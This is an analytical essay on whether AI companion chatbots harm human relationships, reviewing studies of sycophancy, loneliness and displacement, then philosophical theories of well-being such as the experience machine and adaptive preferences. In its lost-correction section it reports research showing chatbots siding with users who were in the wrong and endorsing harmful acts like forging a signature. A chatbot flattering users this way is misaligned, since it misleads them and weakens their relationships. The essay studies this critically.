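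Danaher's standard requires a chatbot to behave as a caring friend would, even when the user won't like it. A chatbot that tells a man he was right to shout at his sister fails this standard, whether or not it has feelings.

Reciprocity is hard for a chatbot to provide. People value being needed as well as being helped, and a user can't lend a chatbot money or sit with it in hospital. Some users still feel needed. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Replika users who believed that the chatbot had emotional needs and felt an obligation towards it.

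Honest correction is the part of a close relationship that a chatbot could most easily supply, because it requires no feelings, only sound judgement and a reply that expresses it. But training a chatbot on human approval can stop it from giving honest correction.

### Four ways a relationship can suffer

Chatbots could damage relationships in at least four ways, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

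| Mechanism | What happens to the man and his sister | What a study would need to find |
|---|---|---|
| Time displaced | He talks to the chatbot on evenings when he used to ring her | Less time with other people |
| Raised standard of comparison | He rings as often, but finds her slow to understand him | Less satisfaction with the same amount of contact |
| Lost practice | He gets worse at listening and apologising | Poorer handling of conversations with people |
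| Lost correction | Nobody tells him that he was unfair to her | More certainty of being right and fewer apologies |

### Lost correction

Cheng and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in March 2026, mainly tests lost correction. The researchers first compared 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with human advisers. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged all of the selected posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

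The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is very probably a difference in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. Human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of the advice requests, and a chart labels each model with its difference from that rate. The average difference is given as 48%, which would put the models at 87% if it means percentage points, but only 58% if it means a relative increase. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The average of the three reported differences (48, 51 and 47) is also about 49.

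For the advice requests and the harmful acts, these rates include only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model did so in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to advice requests. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues took the human advice from professional columnists and the Reddit answers that readers had voted highest. A friend who hears only one side of a quarrel might be less severe than these advisers.

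The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, taking the first step or changing their behaviour.

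| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

These percentages are relative, so the 10% fall in the live chat was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

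Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the replies' effect on relationships. Participants trusted the flattering replies more and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. They often described the flattering chatbots as fair or objective, so they may have thought they were being corrected when they weren't.

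People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but believing it came from AI made no reliable difference to how much it influenced their judgements. Knowing that the adviser is a machine therefore seems to offer little protection against flattery. The result also suggests that a flattering friend would do similar harm, although a friend is not available at all hours and may eventually hear the other person's side.

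The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. The difference in people's willingness to apologise could have arisen because flattery reduced it, disapproval increased it, or both. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval, but this doesn't show how much each kind of reply contributed. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, the flattering chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect on apologies may therefore have come from the disapproving replies, though the two studies measured different things.

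Both studies also measured only what participants said or wrote during the experiment. Neither followed up on whether they apologised or whether the other person forgave them.

### A raised standard of comparison

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their five main studies, with 3,075 participants in total, between January and April 2026. They gave one model, GPT-4o, different instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed what people said, and the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies also used a challenging version that pointed out flaws in people's reasoning.

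In the first study, 228 people rated what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with an AI. They wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from the person close to them than from the AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations). They wanted practical advice roughly equally from both.

In the second study, 391 people talked to one of the chatbots about a problem. They gave the sycophantic version higher ratings than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and reassurance (by 0.73), but not for practical advice. Flattery therefore provided the kinds of support that people had said they would rather get from friends and family.

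In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, talked to a chatbot about their problem, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). The second effect could reduce the time people spend with friends, but the study measured only predictions and did not observe any of these conversations.

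In the fourth study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could be harmful.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. This is a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. This is evidence against the sycophantic chatbot displacing time with others within three weeks, and it is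 consistent with the chatbot raising the standard by which people judge their interactions.

People who used the neutral chatbot reported feeling better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. The gap was only 0.13 points for people who used the sycophantic chatbot, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The sycophantic group also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family.

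The satisfaction result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the measure was exploratory, although Ibrahim and colleagues had registered it in advance. Of their four main outcomes, only the inclination to seek advice from AI changed reliably. Intellectual humility and people's tendency to rate themselves above average didn't change. People also didn't feel reliably less understood by others, though one might have expected them to if they were judging their friends by a higher standard.

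The study compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. People without a chatbot didn't complete the weekly surveys, so we can't tell whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. Neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but many commercial ones do, which might make people feel better understood.

The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, so having good friends didn't clearly protect participants. When given a choice in the fifth study, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot.

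People may also expect a chatbot to be bad for their friendships while still wanting one. PsyPost's *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* describes experiments in which students imagined using an emotionally intelligent chatbot and expected it to improve their psychological well-being but worsen their social well-being. The headline overstates this result because the students only predicted their well-being, and nobody measured what happened to their friendships.

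### Time displaced

An hour with a chatbot takes time away from a friendship only if the user would otherwise have spent that hour with a friend. Most of the evidence comes from people who already use companion chatbots, so it is hard to tell what they would have done without the chatbots.

For a 2025 paper that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbots in words such as "friend" or "partner". The people who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than others who used the platform just as intensively.

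The survey also asked how large a part the chatbots played in people's lives and how much people confided in them. Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' models gives the change in well-being associated with a rise of one standard deviation in each:

| | Mainly for companionship | Mainly for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| More intense use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| More self-disclosure | −0.30 | +0.08 |

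Heavy chatbot use was associated with higher well-being among most users, but there was no association among those who mainly wanted companionship. In that group, people who confided more in their chatbots had lower well-being. Neither difference between the groups was reliable when the researchers identified companionship users by how people described their chatbots instead of by their stated main reason for using them.

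Zhang and colleagues say that people may be unhappy before they start confiding in a chatbot, so the survey doesn't show that confiding makes anyone unhappy. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 18% touched on suicidal thoughts, and someone in that state may confide more because they are desperate.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Companionship use didn't make up for the lower well-being associated with having few close ties, but it didn't make the difference worse. The link between intense use and higher well-being was stronger for people with smaller social circles, at about 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average circle size and 0.14 for someone one above.

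Stanford HAI's news item *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) links intense use by people with small social circles to poor well-being. But these people had lower well-being than others at every level of use.

#### A year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for displacement over a longer period, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and questioning 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more, even allowing for how much they had done so before. Someone who starts by playing a fantasy game may therefore come to treat the chatbot more like a friend.

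At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. People who spent more time with others had higher well-being, by about 0.15. The product of these two figures, about −0.02 or −0.03, is the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that is explained by less time with others.

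In Zhang and colleagues' study, less time with people accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the link between heavier use and lower well-being, although they conclude that it was the main explanation. The estimate is this low because a link of −0.06 remained after they allowed for time with people. That remaining link was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show it was zero.

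The researchers asked about time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether people talked to chatbots and then saw less of their friends, or lost touch with friends and then turned to chatbots. Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because the others had left the recruitment site. Happier people and heavier users were less likely to return, and a statistical correction can only partly account for this.

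#### A month of ChatGPT

Experiments can establish cause more reliably, but the longest have lasted about a month. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

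Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely and also socialised very slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could have produced both results. People who spent more time with ChatGPT finished lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after accounting for their starting levels. But they chose how long to talk, so this finding is only a correlation, and lonely people may have talked for longer.

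The random assignments had small effects. With time spent held constant, the voice versions left people 0.03–0.04 points less lonely on a four-point scale than text did, and personal topics left them 0.03 points lonelier than freely chosen ones. But holding time constant leaves out any effect the voice had by making people talk longer, and they spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text.

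The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no average difference in loneliness between warm and cold chatbots.

### Relief from loneliness

Julian De Freitas and colleagues report more encouraging experimental results in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). Talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In a week-long study, loneliness fell after the daily conversations. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit.

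These results are compatible with the surveys of Character.AI users. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening even if the habit reduces contact with people over a year. Or companions may help at both timescales, and lonelier people may use them more, just as people who take painkillers report more pain than people who don't. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to have a companion or not, then follow them for a year or longer.

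Observational studies have begun to separate cause from effect, but their results are unclear. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research suggesting that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that using chatbots may then deepen their loneliness. In another analysis of the same data, greater chatbot use didn't lead to lower social connection later. The researchers called the work exploratory.

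*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) combines an analysis of social media posts with interviews with 18 users. People who used companions expressed more grief and wrote more about relationships, but also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They may have been getting worse, or they may have become more open about how they already felt. HIIT's summary of the research, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, describes short-term comfort followed by withdrawal from other people.

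Companion chatbots may have opposite effects on different people, which an average would conceal. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. The same systems intensified the emotional states that people brought to them, and the outcomes ranged from good to bad. The interviews can't establish how common each outcome is.

### Lost practice and rehearsal

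None of these experiments directly tests whether people get worse at friendship through lack of practice. To test this, researchers would have to observe how people handle real disagreements with friends before and after a long period of chatbot use, and preferably ask both the users and their friends for their opinions.

Chatbots could plausibly make people less considerate in close relationships, because using one doesn't require remembering a birthday, listening to a long story about work or figuring out why someone has gone quiet. Someone used to that may interrupt a sibling more often without noticing. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that flattery from chatbots could weaken skills such as seeing another person's perspective if it makes people talk to one another less, but they didn't find less contact in their three-week study.

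Chatbots could also give people useful practice at dealing with others. The people interviewed for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* described using chatbots to rehearse social situations as well as for comfort. A shy student can try out ways of telling a flatmate that he never washes up, and find out which sound like an accusation. A woman who left a violent partner can safely practise refusing to see him.

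Rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot is useful only if the rehearsal resembles the real one. A man who wants to apologise to his sister could ask the chatbot to play her, but if it accepts his first apology and thanks him for his honesty, he will have practised for a conversation he is unlikely to have. He would learn more if it interrupted him, brought up old arguments and stayed angry for a while, though he might rate that version poorly.

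### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a separate decision from its withdrawal of the flattering update in April. Users protested on Reddit and X, and some described the change as losing a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology.

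OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, which drew more protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them used it because they preferred its prose style or had built their work around it, not because they were emotionally attached to it.

Many of the protesters wanted GPT-4o in particular. If they had wanted only good conversation, a more capable model should have pleased them. A measure of satisfaction can fail to capture this kind of attachment, which resembles that of someone whose friend moves abroad and who doesn't feel compensated by the offer of a wittier one. Unlike friendship, however, the attachment went in one direction. GPT-4o had no reason to miss its users, and a company could end the relationship by changing which models they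 could select.

A similar case had occurred in 2023, when the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users who felt their companion had become someone else reacted with signs of mourning. Such grief shows that losing a chatbot can hurt people whether or not it had been good for them, just as breaking a habit can.

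The episode also makes it harder to say what respect for users requires. Many had used GPT-4o for months and said clearly that they wanted to keep it, so their behavior matched their stated preference. A company that took the model away for their own good would override both, but one that kept it for as long as people were attached to it would have an incentive to make its next model equally hard to leave.

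### What people would have done otherwise

The case for companion chatbots is strongest for people who have nobody else to talk to. A widower whose friends have died may spend his evenings with a chatbot instead of the television, and no friend loses his company. But when a teenager confides in a chatbot instead of a classmate, the classmate also loses a chance to become a close friend. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that such losses could spread through a community, though they didn't measure this.

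Companion apps may help a few people who are at risk of suicide. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This finding relies on the students' own judgment of what helped, and nobody knows what they would have done without the app. Even so, keeping everyone away from companion apps to protect friendships would harm any people the apps do help in this way.

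Most experiments can't answer this question because they compare one chatbot with another. De Freitas and colleagues' comparisons with a human conversation and with YouTube are more informative about the choice people face, but they cover a short period. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, but someone without a chatbot might get neither. Without one, the man might have asked a friend who took his side and made the quarrel worse, or he might have spoken to nobody and stayed angry for a month.

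Many people don't have a wise friend who tells them the truth, so it would be a mistake to judge a chatbot only against one. But a developer could choose to build a chatbot that is more like that friend. If a man told it about a quarrel with his sister, it could ask what she would say about the quarrel and suggest that he ring her. He could still talk to it at midnight, but he would be less likely to need to talk to it about her again the next day.

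## Whether satisfied preferences make a good life

A company whose chatbot takes the man's side against his sister could defend it by pointing out that he prefers it that way. The defence relies on an argument about what makes a life go well:

1. The system satisfies my preferences.
2. Satisfied preferences are what make a life go well.
3. So the system makes my life go better.

The evidence on clicks and ratings gives reasons to doubt the first premise, but suppose it is true. The second premise is about well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is useful or morally good. Clean water, an example from Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, makes people better off only through its effects. Most people would agree that getting what you want also tends to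 have good effects, but the second premise is stronger because it implies that getting what you want is itself the benefit.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into the three kinds that Parfit distinguished in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). One kind is hedonism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Hedonists' best reason is that it's hard to see how something could benefit a person if it never affected how they felt. Bramble calls this the experience requirement in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*.

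Pleasures don't have much in common, since quenching a thirst feels nothing like reading a tragedy. Parfit therefore suggests that an experience is pleasant because the person wants it while having it. This version of hedonism considers only people's preferences about their own experiences. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. On this view, his choice gave him the better state of mind.

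Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing actually happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. If a man wants his sister to forgive him, his desire is fulfilled when she does, even if he never finds out. It isn't fulfilled if a chatbot falsely convinces him that she has. The theory's main attraction is that each person's own concerns set the standard for their life. Economists also found it practical, because they could infer desires from choices but couldn't measure pleasure.

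The desire-satisfaction theory needs some limit on which desires count. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger and wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers years later without Parfit knowing, it seems odd to say that this improved Parfit's life. Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's own life, but Heathwood objects that this would also exclude a fan's desire for her team to win. The hardest case for the theory is a person who is addicted to a drug and always has enough of it.

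Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Common examples include knowledge, friendship and the development of one's abilities, and Parfit's list of bad things includes being deceived or manipulated. One point in the theory's favour is that it fits how people think about their desires. A woman wants to write a great novel because she thinks it worth doing, not because success would satisfy one of her desires. The theory has most difficulty with someone who has all the good things on the list but neither wants nor enjoys any of them.

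Parfit ends by suggesting a hybrid theory. Perhaps neither pleasure in worthless things nor knowledge or love without pleasure has much value, but a life goes well when someone takes pleasure in knowledge or love. On this view, a satisfied preference is part of the benefit, and the rest depends on what the preference is for. None of these theories is about who may interfere in people's lives, so someone can accept an objective list theory and still oppose paternalism in design.

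### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. Neuropsychologists would stimulate their brains while they floated in a tank, so that they believed they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experiences matter, they should plug in for life.

Nozick thinks you shouldn't plug into the experience machine. People want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. The machine also confines them to a world made by other people. In 1989 he added an example that needs no technology. Few parents would wish their child a happy life in which critics only pretended to admire her work, her husband was secretly unfaithful and her children detested her.

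Desire theorists can explain what is missing in the tank, since a person there who wanted to write a novel hasn't written one. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that some people want to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that the machine would be best for them. Nozick rejected the desire theory. He thought that contact with reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters.

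For decades, many philosophers treated the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism. Researchers then began to vary the thought experiment and ask people what they would choose.

| Choice offered | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original machine | 84% |
| You are already in the machine, and your real life is in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| You are already in the machine, and in real life you are a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
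| A stranger has spent half his life in each, and the machine is far more enjoyable | 45% |
| A stranger has spent half his life in each, and both are equally enjoyable | 90% |

The first and fourth results come from Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and the last from Rowland (2017), *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Felipe De Brigard obtained the other two in 2010 by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in the machine. Half preferred to stay, even if they would have a fortune in Monaco outside it. Most should have wanted to leave if people refuse the machine only because they value reality. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as a possible cause.

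Reversing the story doesn't remove the bias, because it makes the machine the familiar option. Leaving the machine may also mean losing everyone you know, which is a good reason to hesitate. The 13% figure is even weaker evidence, since it comes from only 24 people and many people who value reality would still give it up to avoid prison.

Weijers tried to make both options equally familiar by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly moved back and forth between reality and the machine. A small majority thought he should choose the machine. But Boris had enjoyed himself far more there, so people could have chosen it for him while still thinking reality had some value. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality.

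The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses that result because participants couldn't give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. Participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. A better reason for caution is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still pick reality, in case it matters too, so the 90% doesn't show how much people value it.

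Together, the answers suggest that many people value contact with reality but would trade it for enough pleasure. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, also reads them as trade-offs, but doubts that they reveal what people think has value. Surveys can't settle what is good for people. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that the thought experiment excludes, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, holds that the thought experiment gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out, a moderate position that fits the evidence.

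### The addictive drug

Parfit uses a thought experiment to challenge the view that having more fulfilled desires always makes a life better. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He will give you all the doses you need, so you can always avoid the pain. The injections bring no pleasure and otherwise leave your life unchanged.

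Suppose an addiction gives you a desire of strength 10 every morning, which you always satisfy, and you also have a lasting wish of strength 100 not to be an addict. After a year, the satisfied desires add up to 3,650. The frustrated wish subtracts only 1,200, even if we count it again every month. A theory that adds up desires therefore implies that becoming an addict has greatly improved your life, which is hard to believe.

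A preference theory of well-being can't ignore every desire that a person would rather not have. Parfit shows this with the example of someone in agony, who strongly wants the pain to stop and would rather not have that desire either. If that desire didn't count, severe pain couldn't be bad for anyone.

He prefers to count only global desires, those about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. In the case of addiction, this means counting only your desire not to become an addict and your later wish to be cured. Your daily cravings don't count because you already took them into account when you formed your view of the whole. This reasoning is reasonable for someone who has thought it through, but less convincing for a student who wants above all to be a surgeon, hates almost every day of the work and has never considered what those days amount to overall.

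Global desires can also be badly formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who can stay or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he can't imagine the other lives, but one of them might suit him better.

Some desire theorists revise the theory differently, by counting a desire only if the person finds its object attractive. The addict feels driven to inject but doesn't find it appealing. This resembles the distinction between wanting and liking, and a video app falls between the two. A man who reaches for his phone forty times a day satisfies forty small desires, and the videos, unlike the drug, give him some pleasure. A theorist who discounts the drug entirely would therefore still count part of his viewing.

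### Changing the person to fit the life

Heathwood describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you. You can never go back, but he will also give you a "complacency pill" that gradually makes you want all of it and stop missing what you left. Your present life is good but has disappointments, whereas in the new one you would get nearly everything you wanted.

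This case has the same problem as the ten-day example with two feeds: the new life looks better by the desires you would come to have, but worse by the desires you have now. A forum essay, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, considers a similar pill and argues that taking it could be worse for someone who would rather honour the attachments they already have.

However, Parfit gives a good argument against always judging by present desires. He imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* and being glad that he did. His gladness doesn't prove that he had the better evening, because he might have been just as glad to have gone to a party instead. If gladness were proof, each evening would be better than the other. He concludes that we should compare how strongly he would have preferred each evening while living it. A person could therefore be content with a life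 or an app throughout and still have been better off with something else.

Heathwood defends this way of comparing lives, although it favours the billionaire's offer. Judging by present desires would count against the offer, but it would also imply that a homesick student who comes to love her new city has been harmed by the move.

### Adaptive preferences

People's desires can shrink to fit their lives without anyone engineering the change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the example of Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. They form without the person noticing and relieve frustration by changing the desire instead of the situation. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself not to want what one can't have. If satisfied preferences made a life go well, the fox would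 be as well off without the grapes as with them.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that poverty has this effect on a large scale. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were probably worse off. Sen concluded that we should assess how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they say they are.

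Martha Nussbaum developed the idea in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less pay than men and didn't protest, because she took the arrangement for granted. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and play, that she thinks every society should secure for its members.

The user of a feed might stop wanting things that the feed can't supply, such as a friend who disagrees with him. The comparison with the people Sen and Nussbaum describe isn't exact, because they adapted to having too little and he has more to watch than anyone could get through.

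#### The charge of insult

Calling a preference adaptive can be insulting, since it suggests that the person is a dupe whose opinion about her own life doesn't count. Uma Narayan made this objection in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), drawing on interviews with women in Delhi who lived in seclusion and veiled themselves. They disliked some of the restrictions but valued the standing that came with them, and they knew they were making a compromise. Elizabeth Barnes has raised a similar worry about disabled people, whose satisfaction with their lives others often explain away as adaptation.

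Adapting your desires to your options can also be wise. Nobody thinks a runner with bad knees who comes to love gardening needs help. To distinguish his case from Jayamma's, we have to say that fair pay matters in a way that running doesn't. So critics who use adaptive preferences against the second premise are usually relying on something like an objective list.

Serene Khader accepts this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. She treats the label as a reason to find out more from the person, not as permission to overrule her. This answers much of the charge that the label is insulting, but someone still has to define basic flourishing.

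### Preferences with better information

Many desire theorists would rather correct people's desires than replace them with a list of goods. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by having a person repeatedly and vividly consider the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. He counted the desires that survive as rational. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. He also held that society should disregard antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism or envy, but whether satisfying them benefits the person who has them is a separate question.

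Peter Railton noticed in 1986 that a fully informed person would have odd desires, and would never want to look anything up, for example. He therefore asked what a fully informed version of you would want you to want, given your actual situation. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids.

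Asking what someone would want if they were fully informed works well when they lack a plain fact. When the choice is between ways of life, it is less clear which facts to include and how vividly to present them. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who vividly pictured other people's insides might no longer want to be near them, which wouldn't show that company was bad for him. Anyone who leaves such facts out as irrelevant is already relying on a view of what matters. David Sobel (1994) added that one person can't compare some lives from the inside, because knowing what it is like to be a monk, for example, may require being unable to imagine being anything else.

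Sobel also questioned why the informed self should have authority over the actual one. With more knowledge and experience, the informed self might have different tastes, or see the ordinary person's life as hardly worth living. In Railton's version, the informed self advises the actual one, but a good adviser must also care about the person they advise, and being well informed doesn't guarantee that.

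Suppose opera bores a man, but an informed version of him would want him to love it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that taking him to the opera wouldn't satisfy any desire he has, so a theorist who thinks it would still benefit him has adopted an objective list theory and is using informed desires only to find out what belongs on the list. Information may not remove strange desires. John Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician who knows all the alternatives and still wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Some desire theorists accept that this would be the best life for such a person, but many other philosophers reject this view.

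All these revisions make the original argument harder to use. If only global or informed preferences count, a company has to show that its system satisfies those, and neither kind appears in a record of clicks or ratings.

### Psychological needs

Objective-list theorists have to decide what belongs on the list, and one suggestion is to include needs that all people share. In self-determination theory, which they developed from the 1970s onwards, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose three such needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy here means acting willingly, with a sense that one's actions are one's own. Competence means being effective at what one does, and relatedness means caring for others and feeling that they care in return.

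Self-determination theory grew out of experiments on rewards. In 1971 Deci paid some students for solving puzzles that they already enjoyed. When the payments stopped, these students tended to spend less of their free time on the puzzles than before. A 1999 review of 128 experiments by Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that expected rewards such as money generally reduced interest in enjoyable tasks, whereas praise increased it. Other researchers disputed how general the effect was. The experiments concern motivation, so they support only part of the theory.

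Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better met had higher well-being in all four countries, and the link was about as strong among people who said they didn't much want those needs met. Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009) followed recent American graduates for a year. Well-being improved among those who made progress towards close relationships and personal growth, but not among those who made progress towards the wealth, fame and good looks they wanted.

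Both studies used questionnaires, and being cheerful may lead people to rate their friendships, abilities and freedom more highly. The list of needs is also open to dispute. When Sheldon and colleagues (2001) asked students about the most satisfying events in their lives, self-esteem ranked as high as the three needs on the list.

Even perfect evidence that people need autonomy wouldn't refute hedonism. Researchers test whether something is a need by checking whether people who have it are happier, more satisfied or less distressed. A hedonist can agree that autonomy makes people happy and add that this is the only reason it is good for them. The scales also measure whether people feel autonomous, and people who have been successfully manipulated can still feel that way.

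### Brave New World

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a world government grows people in bottles and designs each one for a job. It deprives the lowest caste, the Epsilons, of oxygen before birth so they will be content with simple work. Recorded voices teach sleeping children to be glad to belong to their caste. Adults have casual sex, constant entertainment and soma, a drug that removes unhappiness. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, boasts that people "never want what they can't get". John, who grew up outside this society reading Shakespeare, replies by claiming the right to be unhappy.

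A hedonist can point to flaws in the society of *Brave New World*. John's mother takes so much soma that it kills her, and a few intelligent citizens are miserable. But if Mond fixed those flaws, the hedonist would have to admit that most people in that society live better than most people in ours. Some hedonists follow John Stuart Mill, who thought that pleasures such as reading Shakespeare are higher in quality than physical ones. Critics reply that if something other than pleasantness makes a pleasure better, pleasure isn't the only thing that matters.

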